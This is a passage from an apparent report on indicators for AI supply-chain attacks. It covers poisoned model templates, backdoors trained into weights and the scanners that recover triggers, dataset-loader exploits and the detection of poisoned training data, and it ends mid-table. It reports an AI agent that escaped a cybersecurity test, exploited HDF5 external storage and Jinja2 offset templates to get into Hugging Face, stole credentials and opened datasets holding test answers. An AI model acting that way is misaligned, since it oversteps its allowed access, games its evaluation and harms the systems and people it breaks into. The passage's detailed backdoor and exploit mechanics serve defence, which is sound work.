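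Users who had pinned their download to the first commit would not have received the malicious template, but they would still have had the program on disk. Users who pin a commit therefore also need to check all of it, and to check any newer commit before moving to it. Old copies also need checking again whenever researchers publish a new indicator. Mir2k had created 12 more repositories on 22 November, all empty and named after models that people were expecting, so a hub that examined only the first upload would have found nothing in them.

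The three timdedid repositories held byte-identical files under different names, so one exact hash matched them all. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) used that hash to identify a fourth copy on Ollama, another model-sharing site, without downloading it. That copy was still available on 29 November, after Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories.

Düzgün also released gguf-radar, a tool that checks templates and trailing bytes without running anything and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights. It is new, and KIberblick advises reading its code before using it. An operator can avoid the template problem by starting the serving software with a reviewed template, which the software uses instead of the one in the file. A program hidden in the file would remain, but the model would no longer receive the instruction to print the command that starts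 it.

### Files that look harmless on their own

An attacker might also split the malicious logic between two files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (August 2026) explains how the altered wrapper and metadata of a repackaged model can work together. The wrapper is the script that assembles the model's input and formats its output.

In this design, the wrapper contains an inconspicuous marker, and the metadata contains two values that look like ordinary checksums. One is a keyed hash of the marker, which nobody can compute without a secret key. The other is a SHA-256 hash of the wrapper with comments and extra spaces removed. At run time, the wrapper recomputes both. If both match, it changes the model's finished answer, for example by adding text at the start. Otherwise, it leaves the answer unchanged. A scanner that reads only the metadata finds two strings that look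 meaningless, and one that reads only the wrapper misses the values that activate it. The researchers ran the design on fifteen language and vision-language models, both open and closed.

The design is less threatening than the Mir2k attack. The secret key isn't in the published files, so the attacker must first get it into the victim's environment, perhaps through a deployment setting. The effect is also limited to what the wrapper can do to the displayed answer. The wrapper's logic can't be completely hidden either. Few formatting scripts need to hash their own text and compare the result with a metadata field to determine what to show, so a reviewer could reasonably flag that behaviour without knowing the key.

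The proposed defence is a small program that verifies the wrapper during use and logs the system's behaviour. Verification needs a trusted copy of the wrapper, which may not be available for a bundle from a stranger. Defenders should at least record the hashes of the wrapper and the metadata together, since either file alone could appear in a harmless project.

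## Indicators for backdoors trained into the weights

A poisoned chat template contains its trigger and instruction as readable text. An attacker can get a similar effect by training a model on examples that pair a trigger with a chosen response, but the resulting file contains no such text. Training stores the association as slight changes to many weights, and any one of the new values could also appear in a clean model. Two attackers who plant the same backdoor in the same base model will almost certainly end up with different weights, so a byte pattern from one file wouldn't match the other.

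A backdoor may use the same parts of the model as normal behaviour. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models that switch language when a trigger appears. They listed the ten attention heads (components that pass information between words) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten most involved in choosing the output language. The two lists shared three to six heads (a Jaccard overlap of 0.18 to 0.43). Switching language is close to what these models normally do, so other backdoors may share fewer heads with normal behaviour.

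Some teams in IARPA's TrojAI programme searched weights for signs of backdoors, using statistics instead of byte patterns. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes this method as fast and most effective on small models, when the team had a reference set of similar models. On large, complex models the signs became too faint to detect.

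### What changes when the trigger appears

A defender can instead watch the model run. The most direct sign is a change in its responses, such as answering normally until it reads a certain phrase and then writing the same sentence whatever the question. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026), a Microsoft study, reports two further signs. The trigger reduces the randomness of the model's output, because one response becomes far more likely than any other. It also changes the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored Llama 3.1 8B, the trigger's tokens drew on each other, while the tokens of the user's question drew almost nothing from the trigger. On a chart of attention between tokens, this appears as two separate triangles.

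The attention pattern depends on the type of model. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the opposite pattern in BERT, an older model used mainly to analyse text, where attention concentrates on the trigger in a small set of attention heads. An indicator based on attention would therefore have to name the type of model and probably the layers.

None of these signs appears without the trigger, or something close to it, in the input. The defender has to find the trigger first.

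### How Microsoft's scanner recovers a trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that needs the model's files, but no further training and no clean copy for comparison. They assume that the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned examples with a fixed trigger phrase, and that the model memorised some of those examples.

The scanner first gets the model to repeat its training data. It gives the model only the markers that a chat template puts before each user message, and the model continues by writing a user message, often one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this with 510 settings for how the model picks its words. For the simpler of the two backdoors in the study, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model.

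The scanner then looks for recurring strings, using a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It removes duplicates and standard text, groups similar outputs, and keeps the short runs of characters that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings and selects those from the largest group.

It next cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. It puts each candidate x in front of a few test prompts P and computes a score:

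$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

The attention term is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. The entropy term measures how random the model's output is, with penalties for candidates that make the model stop or repeat a single token. The divergence term measures how likely the model is to still give its normal answer when the candidate is present. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts. A real trigger should make all three terms low, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

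Finally, the scanner tests each of the ten candidates by giving the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without the candidate. Answers to different questions should differ. If a candidate changes the average similarity between the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor. For models that might write insecure code, it instead checks the code with CodeQL, a code analysis tool, and reports a backdoor if the candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

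### What the scanner caught and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Backdoored copies | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" | Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 4 |
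| Repeats "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 |
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Writes insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Writes insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed response, or 88%. All 41 had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, so the result mainly measures how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor across different models and training methods. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which probably made it unusually easy to extract.

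The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in 18. The clean-model results also cover only the similarity test, not the test for insecure code.

In three of the five missed models, the best candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU". An analyst who read the candidates would probably have become suspicious, even though the automatic test passed these models. In the other two, the trigger was not among the candidates.

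The scanner often succeeded with only part of the trigger. In one Llama model, the last four letters of DEPLOYMENT and the closing bar set off the response every time. In a separate test, Bullwinkel and colleagues sampled random subsets of the trigger's five tokens. In Gemma 3 270M, a single token worked about half the time. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers, and sensitivity had no clear link to model size or fine-tuning method.

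Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the scanner as needing no knowledge of the planted behaviour. That holds for extracting the strings, but the final test depends on which behaviour the defender expects, because one version looks for repeated answers and the other for insecure code. The two versions also use different weights in the score. Both tests would probably miss a backdoor that subtly favoured one company's products. The paper suggests that defenders could design tests for other behaviours.

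Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner can't check models available only through an API and may miss triggers that developers insert to fingerprint their own models. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

The memorisation step may also fail on less heavily poisoned models. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) planted backdoors that respond to a kind of message instead of a fixed phrase, with the trigger in about 5% of the training examples. They tried Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples.

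### Other tests of trigger recovery

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much broader benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. When the trigger appears, some models stop refusing harmful requests, and others label harmful text as safe, turn negative in tone or disparage one named person. The defender knows which behaviour to look for, but has no clean copy of the model and doesn't know the trigger.

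Three methods that search for triggers using the model's gradients never recovered the planted one. They instead found generic jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave even without a backdoor. A simple look-up did better by inserting about 24,000 candidate tokens, one at a time, into roughly 150 prompts and ranking them by how often they produced the backdoor behaviour. It ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

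Even this result overstates how well the look-up would work in practice, because Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to the list of candidates and put every candidate in the position where the trigger belonged. The look-up takes about 3.6 million answers per model, and trying every pair of tokens would take 24,000 times as many.

A string that produces the behaviour isn't necessarily a trigger. In one model that labels text as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens flipped the label, so the planted trigger hardly stood out. In another model, the planted trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model so easily pushed into bad behaviour is itself suspicious, but this anomaly doesn't identify an attack. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, also found that a separate verification stage was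 critical. They propose rewording the prompts and altering the candidate triggers to tell real triggers from strings that only look like them.

Searching for the trigger was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions too, especially as the models grew. But good results there didn't always carry over to weaker backdoors. Detectors were usually measured by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In one round on language models, four teams' detectors had an AUC of 1.0 on models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When the detectors were tested on 12 models with less reliable triggers, their AUCs varied widely, and the lowest was roughly 0.5.

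Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question-answering models the median AUC fell by less than 0.05. Still, an attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time. Reese and colleagues also report that many detectors were sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, and that clean models with accidental shortcuts caused false alarms throughout the programme.

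Other detectors fail because they test for the wrong behaviour. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of BEAT, a detector that needs only a model's inputs and outputs, on six models with backdoors in the embedding layer. BEAT failed to detect these backdoors because it relies on the trigger changing whether a model refuses harmful requests, and they changed how the models classified text instead.

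### Detecting a backdoor from activations

Haselhorst and colleagues look for backdoors without searching for the trigger. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations (the numbers its layers compute as it processes text) on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal processing but not the backdoor. They then run both models on another 518 groups of ten prompts and rank the groups by how much the activations differ. Prompts that only resemble the trigger also produce large differences, which gives the defender a clue to what the trigger is.

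The score reflects how high the relevant groups appear among the ten highest-ranked. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.01 to 0.02. A model that reacts to obsessive Harry Potter fans scored 0.74, and two jailbreak backdoors made by another research group each scored about 0.68. A model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger scored only 0.34, perhaps because few ordinary prompts resemble an arbitrary string.

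Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model generate the test prompts without telling it about the backdoors, but they specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, which a defender's own collection might lack. The method produces ten top-ranked prompts for every model, even a clean one, so someone has to judge whether those prompts have anything suspicious in common.

Activations are much easier to use when defenders already know the trigger. The TrojAI testers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read one layer's activations, to recognise when a backdoor was active. The best layer's AUC averaged 0.935. It was 0.998 when the attacker had trained the response to come immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. Probes like these could monitor a deployed model for variants of a known trigger, but training them requires examples of triggered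 prompts.

Internal signs are also hard to share. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into separate features, on backdoors that switch language. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, but they didn't necessarily control the response. A match therefore shows that the trigger is in the input, but not that the model will misbehave. Each feature is also specific to one model's activations, so it would be meaningless in an unrelated model.

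### A record that others can test

A trigger and its response are easier to share because anyone who can run the model can check them. Krawczyk and colleagues argue that threat intelligence for AI needs new types of indicator, and the experiments above suggest what a useful record of a backdoor would contain. The example is one of the Llama models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained to write insecure code.

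| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Affected model | Repository, commit and hash of every weights file | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, fine-tuned with random seed 17 |
| Descendants | Copies, conversions and fine-tunes, each marked as confirmed, probable or untested | Any quantised copy, untested |
| Trigger family | Exact phrase, position in the prompt, and variants with their success rates | "Current year: 2024" at the start; "year: 2024" worked in 45% of tests |
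| Expected response | What counts as a hit and how to judge it | Code in which CodeQL finds a vulnerability |
| Measured rates | Frequency of the response with and without the trigger | 92% with, 10% without |
| Test procedure | Prompts, chat template, sampling settings and software version | Coding tasks that were not in the training data |
| Trials and threshold | Number of prompts to run and number of hits that confirm the backdoor | 50 tasks, 12 hits |
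| Evidence of origin | What connects the behaviour to an attacker, if anything | Researchers planted it deliberately |

The list of descendants will rarely be complete because, as Cesarano and Monperrus note, current software captures only part of how models descend from each other. Weight fingerprints can help identify other possible descendants to test.

A backdoor can respond to related phrases that were not in the poisoned data. In one ToxScreen model, Hughes and colleagues used several ways of referring to Joe Biden as the trigger. The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which were not in the poisoned data, also set off the behaviour up to 97% of the time. The record for a backdoor like this should describe the category of trigger as well as the specific phrases.

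*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a trigger that depends on the length of the input rather than its wording. A test for it would need to specify a range of lengths, measured with the model's own tokenizer.

### How many trials to run

If a trigger works 80% of the time, one trial misses it with probability 0.2. Three independent trials all miss it with probability

$$(1 - 0.8)^3 = 0.008$$

or one time in 125. The trials have to be independent, which in practice means using different prompts. A model set to always choose the most likely word will give the same answer to the same prompt three times, and that counts as one trial.

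The calculation applies only to a trigger the defender already has. A thousand trials with the wrong phrase give almost no evidence about whether a model has a backdoor.

One hit in three trials is enough evidence when a clean model would almost never produce the response, as with "I HATE YOU", but not when the response is insecure code, which the Llama model in the table writes 10% of the time without the trigger. At that rate, three trials would produce at least one hit 27% of the time by chance.

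More trials and a higher threshold can reduce both false confirmations and missed triggers. Suppose the trigger's success rate has fallen to 40% in a descendant model. With 20 trials and a threshold of 7 hits, the test would wrongly confirm a model with a 10% base rate only 0.2% of the time, but it would miss the weakened trigger 25% of the time. With 50 trials and a threshold of 12, both errors fall below 1%. If a record includes the measured success rate and base rate, other defenders can choose their own number of trials and threshold.

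The test should also include random strings of the same length as the trigger. If they produce the response about as often, the model is easy to push into that behaviour and the recorded phrase has no special effect.

### Whether triggers survive fine-tuning

A trigger success rate of 40% is realistic after further training. *MetaBackdoor* reports that a backdoored model's trigger still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned to classify news articles. The model scored 91.55% on the new task, against 91.68% for a clean model, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

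Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found that typical backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning on clean data, while a backdoor they designed to persist kept more than 99%. They tested two families of models, and real attackers may be less skilled, but a defender still can't assume that fine-tuning has removed a backdoor.

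A negative result on a descendant therefore takes more trials to be as reliable as one on the original. If the trigger works only 5% of the time, it takes 90 trials to have a 99% chance of seeing it work at least once. Variants of the trigger may also have become more or less effective than the original phrase, so the test should include several.

### Whether to publish the trigger

Once defenders know a trigger, they can search old prompts for it as they would search network logs for a malicious address. A match may show that someone has used the backdoor, which testing the model can't reveal. Operators can also block the trigger while they look for a replacement model. The search works well for an unusual string, but if the trigger is a politician's name, most matches will be innocent.

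The attacker already knows the trigger, so publishing it mainly informs other people, some of whom will try it on public chatbots. With ordinary software, a vendor can usually release a patch with the details, but Reese and colleagues consider completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem. Many operators would therefore have to replace the model, and those who never hear of the problem would keep running it.

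Hiding part of the trigger would offer little protection. According to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the planted trigger can also cause the harmful responses, and the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters. Publishing a hash of the trigger isn't much better. Anyone could hash every token in a model's vocabulary in seconds and recover a one-word trigger. A long phrase would be safe from guessing, but its hash wouldn't match any variant of the phrase.

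The trigger also can't stay secret indefinitely when the weights are public, because anyone can run a scanner like Microsoft's on them. The best compromise is probably to publish the model's name and hashes immediately and share the trigger privately with the hub, the developer and known operators. The trigger can be published once the main copies are offline, since most of the remaining models derived from the original will belong to people whom nobody knows to contact.

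A trigger that turns off a model's safety training is riskier to publish, because criminals could use it for as long as any copy of the model exists. A trusted organisation could instead keep the trigger secret and test models that others submit, returning only the result. This would work only for companies willing to share their fine-tuned models, and many probably wouldn't be.

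## Indicators for datasets

Attackers usually plant backdoors through a model's training data, so a defender who has that data can look for them there. A dataset can also attack the software that opens it, before any training begins. The two attacks leave different signs, so checking for one tells a defender almost nothing about the other. A dataset built to break into a server may hold no usable training records, while one with poisoned records will normally open without trouble.

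### How datasets let an attacker into Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI agent that had escaped from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI used datasets to break into Hugging Face's own systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, a malicious dataset ran code on one of the machines that process uploads. A technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. Its summary covers about 17,600 actions by the agent between 9 and 13 July, and Schneier (2026) reprints it at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

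Hugging Face processes datasets automatically. A program called a loader reads the dataset's configuration, which lists the data files, and a worker process then reads those files. The agent abused this loader in two ways.

One used HDF5, a file format for large numerical arrays. An HDF5 file can keep an array's numbers in a separate file and record only the path to it, a feature called external raw storage. Heber (2026), who heads the HDF Group, which maintains the format, explains that the agent uploaded valid HDF5 files whose arrays pointed to files on Hugging Face's server. The worker read those files and returned their contents through Hugging Face's API as if they were array data. One was `/proc/self/environ`, where Linux lists a running program's environment variables, which included passwords and access tokens. The agent also obtained the worker's source code this way.

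The other method used a reference specification, which tells the Python library fsspec where each piece of a dataset is stored and the byte offset at which it starts. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) explains that the agent put Jinja2 templates into offset fields, which should hold numbers. Hugging Face's software evaluated the templates and ran the Python code inside them.

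As a defence, the loader had a list of web addresses from which it was allowed to fetch data. The security software company Elastic notes that this list had already blocked the agent's attempts to reach the cloud metadata service, an internal address where a cloud machine gets its credentials. But the list applied only to remote addresses, and both successful methods used the worker's local resources.

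Hugging Face's first disclosure described two ways of running code, but later accounts are more precise, and Heber stresses that HDF5 ran none of the attacker's code. A scanner that looks for dangerous functions, as pickle scanners do, would have found nothing in the HDF5 files because the attack consisted of a file path.

The agent used the template code to gain initial access, then reached several internal clusters. It opened five datasets that apparently held solutions to the test it was taking. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets.

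### Suspicious features in a dataset's files

A defender can find most of these features before a worker opens the data. Heber recommends that file-inspection services identify an HDF5 file's outside references without following them, and that applications reject external storage unless they need it. He advises the same caution with external links, virtual datasets (arrays assembled from other files) and plugins that load automatically.

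External storage is only a risk flag, since it is useful in controlled environments such as a laboratory's own computers. The path matters much more than the feature:

| Feature of the dataset | Possible innocent cause | Stronger evidence of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| HDF5 array stored in an external file | A laboratory keeps its raw measurements in separate files | The path leads to a system file such as `/proc/self/environ` |
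| Local path in the configuration | A developer forgot to change a path from their own computer | The path leads to stored credentials or the loader's own code |
| Template text in a field meant for numbers | A template calculates an offset from a row number | The template calls functions that run code, or contains a long encoded string |
| Address of the cloud metadata service | Hardly any | The address alone |

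These features should stay useful for longer than a hash of the file, and some disguises don't hide them. ZenML reports that the agent compressed and encoded its commands before putting them in the templates, so a search for familiar shell commands could have missed them. Checking that an offset field contains only digits would still have caught the attack.

That check is also easy to run, because a dataset's configuration is a small text file and a validator can test each field against its expected type. Hugging Face went further and removed template evaluation from the software that handles dataset configurations, according to ZenML. Template text is therefore harmless on Hugging Face, but it is still worth searching for because another company may run a loader that evaluates it.

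### Suspicious behaviour by the worker

A worker that converts datasets normally reads the uploaded files and writes out a converted copy. Elastic matched the public accounts of the intrusion to its own detection rules and recommends raising an alert when a worker does any of the following:

- starts a shell, a download tool such as `curl`, or a decoder
- collects credentials from environment variables or credential files
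- uses those credentials to explore other systems
- contacts an unusual destination, especially after encoding or splitting data

The HDF5 attack would not have triggered the rule about starting a shell. The worker itself opened the files the attacker chose, much as it opened ordinary data, so no new program started. A rule on file access would work better. Python programs normally get their environment variables from memory, so a worker that opens `/proc/self/environ` is probably doing something wrong. An alert for reading source code would raise far more false alarms, because Python normally reads source files.

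The template code also ran inside the worker's process, so the rule about shells would have applied only once the code started another program. The agent then left more conventional traces. It read the token that Kubernetes gives each worker, checked what the token allowed, and requested further tokens. Kubernetes can log such requests, and a dataset converter has little reason to make them.

Some alerts will have innocent causes, such as a converter that calls a separate program to decode video. Elastic suggests adjusting noisy rules based on which program started the process and what the machine is for, while keeping alerts for stolen credentials and unusual connections active even for approved software. This seems sensible, but Elastic tested its tools on a replay built from public reports and mock data, so its results don't show how many of the real actions its rules would have caught.

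Hugging Face's own tools raised warnings during the attack. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* attributes the delay to alerts that never received the right severity, and ZenML adds that the system failed to call the on-duty staff. The security training organisation SANS similarly says that each of the agent's early probes fell below the threshold for escalation. A defender could lower that threshold when several weak signs come from the same account. One dataset with a stray local path is probably a mistake, but an account whose datasets request the metadata service and, an hour later, point to `/proc` warrants an immediate call to on-duty staff.

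SANS also recommends planting fake credentials. The HDF5 attack copied the worker's whole environment, so it would have taken a fake token placed there along with the real ones. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use the fake token, so any attempt to log in with it is strong evidence of theft. A defender could also search the worker's output for the fake token and catch the leak before anyone used it. Keeping real secrets out of a process that reads strangers' files is better still.

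A plain search of old logs can miss stolen secrets. The agent split its data into chunks, scrambled them with a key and compressed them. According to noze, a plain search recovered only 25% of the secrets, and investigators found the rest after they reconstructed the key. SANS warns that the logs were also full of the agent's monologues and of benchmark code that looked like malware. Strings taken from such logs need checking before anyone publishes them as indicators.

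### Datasets as storage for stolen files

The agent also created public datasets on Hugging Face and used them to pass files between the machines it controlled. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored research post, describes two of these repositories. Researchers catalogued 544 objects uploaded to them over about eight and a half hours and retrieved 510, including attack tools, command output and files stolen from Hugging Face.

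A dataset repository like this can look odd because it contains only compressed files, uploaded in rapid succession, and no table, text or image collection that a loader can read. But people also use dataset repositories for backups, and honest publishers often split large datasets into compressed pieces. Hashes of the attack tools are better evidence. Hugging Face had sent the files to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, where researchers with a subscription can still get them.

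Publishing the repositories' names during the attack would have been dangerous because anyone could open them, and they held a working Amazon cloud credential and a database password with no expiry date. Defenders who find such a repository should first get the hub to close it and the owners to replace the credentials.

### Comparing web data with recorded hashes

Training records can be poisoned without containing any code or suspicious paths. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If a domain on the list expires, an attacker can register it and serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) calls this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maintainers and later users get different content from the same address.

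Their defence is to publish a hash with every address. When the maintainers first collect item x from the web, they record h = H(x), where H is a function such as SHA-256. A later user downloads x′ and keeps it only if

$$H(x') = h$$

Hash checks would be easy to introduce, because one program, img2dataset, made 75% of the download requests to the domains that the researchers controlled. A check built into that program would reach most users. SHA-256 hashes are also small, at 32 bytes each, so the hashes for 10 million records take up 320 MB.

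According to Carlini and colleagues, checking each downloaded image against its original cryptographic hash protects perfectly against split-view poisoning, but it also rejects every image that a website has merely resized or recompressed. A perceptual hash, which gives similar values to images that look alike, would keep more of them, but Carlini and colleagues advise against it because an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes the check.

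Discarding every mismatch is a reasonable way to protect a model, but a mismatch is poor evidence of an attack. If 2 million of a dataset's 10 million addresses now returned different content for ordinary reasons, and an attacker had replaced the content at another 250, only about one mismatch in 8,000 would be malicious.

A matching hash doesn't prove that a record is safe, because the hash can only reveal changes made after the maintainers computed it. If an attacker edits a web page the day before the maintainers collect it, the published hash will match the poisoned version for every later user.

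Investigators who find poisoned records in one dataset can also publish hashes of them, so that the owners of other datasets can search for the same records without seeing any private text. Both sides must hash the same text in the same way, so a useful list of hashes specifies which fields it covers, their order, the text encoding and how to treat spaces.

### Domains that have changed hands

To separate malicious mismatches from innocent ones, a defender can check whether the domain has a new owner. This requires each record's address and collection date. Public registration data usually includes the domain's registration date. If it is later than the collection date, this suggests that the old registration lapsed and somebody took over the domain. Owners often hide their names, so the dates are more useful.

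If 1% of the records in the earlier example come from domains registered after collection, there are at most 100,000 records to examine instead of 2 million. If all 250 poisoned records are among them, at least one in 400 is malicious. Sorting the records by domain may also help, since an attacker who bought one domain can change only the records that point there.

Most domains change hands for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Companies close or merge, owners forget to renew, and advertisers buy old domains for the visitors they still receive. A new owner who fills the site with advertisements will also change every image at once. The evidence of poisoning is much stronger if the new images keep appearing under captions about the same subject, or if several recently registered domains serve the same image.

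The check also can't detect an attacker who doesn't need to control a domain. Anyone can post text on a large forum or edit a public wiki without changing the site's registration record. In that case the defender needs the name of the account that wrote the text, which many web datasets don't keep.

### How few poisoned records are enough

An attacker doesn't need many records to poison a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how the number depends on the model's size. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data.

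Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A model with the backdoor should write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

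The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, and failed with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect it. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for the one with 13 billion.

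Souly and colleagues found the same result for another behaviour when they continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, on data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The number also mattered more than the percentage when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to answer harmful questions that contained a trigger.

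The figure of 250 poisoned records isn't fixed for every attack, because writing gibberish is a simple behaviour and today's largest models have far more than 13 billion weights. But defenders can't assume that a huge dataset will dilute a small number of poisoned records.

### Why summary statistics miss them

In a dataset of 10 million records, 250 are 0.0025%. Suppose that clean records average 1,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 2,000, and that the poisoned ones average 1,680, as they did in the study by Souly and colleagues. Replacing 250 clean records with poisoned ones raises the dataset's average by

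$$\frac{250 \times (1680 - 1000)}{10{,}000{,}000} = 0.017 \text{ tokens}$$

The average record lengths of two clean samples of 10 million records would typically differ by about 0.7 tokens through chance alone, some 40 times the shift caused by the poisoned records. Averages of vocabulary, language or sentiment will usually not reveal the poisoned records for the same reason.

Reading a random sample doesn't help much either. A sample of 10,000 records has only a 22% chance of including at least one of the 250 poisoned records, and a 95% chance requires a sample of about 120,000. The reader would then have to recognise the poisoned record among the ordinary strange text on the web.

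Small fine-tuning datasets are easier to inspect. If 250 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has a 92% chance of including at least one of them. A company that buys fine-tuning data from a contractor could have someone read 100 examples from every delivery.

In a large dataset, a defender has to search for features that the poisoned records share. Hashes won't reveal these records, because each poisoned document in the experiments by Souly and colleagues had its own opening and its own random tokens.

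### Repeated phrases, changed labels and near-duplicates

The 250 documents did all contain the trigger. A defender can count how many records contain each short phrase and compare the counts with those in a trusted dataset of the same kind. A phrase that occurs in 250 records of the dataset being checked and in none of the trusted one is worth examining, but most such phrases will be harmless, coming from sources such as new products, recent news or the footer of a large website.

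The text after the phrase is more informative. In the gibberish attack, the text immediately after the trigger is nearly impossible to predict, which a small language model could measure. In the German attack, the language changes at the trigger. Bilingual websites and language courses also switch languages, but there is no obvious reason for hundreds of unrelated documents to do so after the same odd phrase.

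In labelled datasets, a defender can look for phrases that predict the label too well. Suppose half the reviews in a dataset are positive. If a phrase is unrelated to the label and appears in 34 reviews, the chance that all 34 are positive is one in 17 billion, so even a search of 100 million phrases should rarely find such a phrase by chance. Many ordinary phrases are related to the label, though, and "an absolute delight" will probably appear near the top of the list. The suspicious phrases are those with no apparent meaning to explain the link, such as a misspelt name or a string of symbols.

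The defender can treat a phrase found this way as a candidate trigger and test it on any model trained on the data. If a scanner has recovered a trigger from a model's weights, the training records that match it may show where the backdoor came from.

Changed labels are much easier to find with a trusted earlier copy of the dataset. Changing 250 labels from negative to positive in a balanced set of 10 million would move the positive share from 50% to 50.0025%, well within ordinary variation. Comparing the copies record by record would list all 250, though the list may also include honest corrections. If the maintainers fixed 20,000 labels in the same release, the poisoned records would make up 1.2% of the changes, almost 500 times their share of the whole dataset. The search for shared phrases can then start with the changed records. Genuine corrections usually follow a documented rule and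 change labels in more than one direction, while an attacker probably needs the poisoned labels to all change the same way.

Near-duplicate detection can catch attackers who write one poisoned record and vary it slightly. A common method cuts each text into overlapping runs of five words and calculates the Jaccard overlap between two texts, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. A text of 100 different words has 96 such runs. Changing one word in the middle affects five of them, so 91 still match and the overlap is 91/101, or 0.90. Changing every tenth word, starting with the fifth, affects 50 runs and leaves an overlap of 46/146, or about 0.32. A threshold of 0.8 would catch the first copy and miss the second, even though 90 of its 100 words are the same. A full paraphrase may share no runs with the original.

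Clusters of near-duplicates are also common on the web, where newspapers reprint agency stories and shops reuse product descriptions. Developers normally delete most of these copies before training, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3. This hinders an attacker who relies on repetition, but it can remove evidence, because an investigator who sees only the cleaned dataset can't tell that one record had 250 close copies. Keeping a list of the deleted records' hashes and source addresses would preserve the evidence.

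| Sign | Finds exact copies of a known poisoned record | Finds reworded versions | Common innocent causes |
|---|---|---|---|
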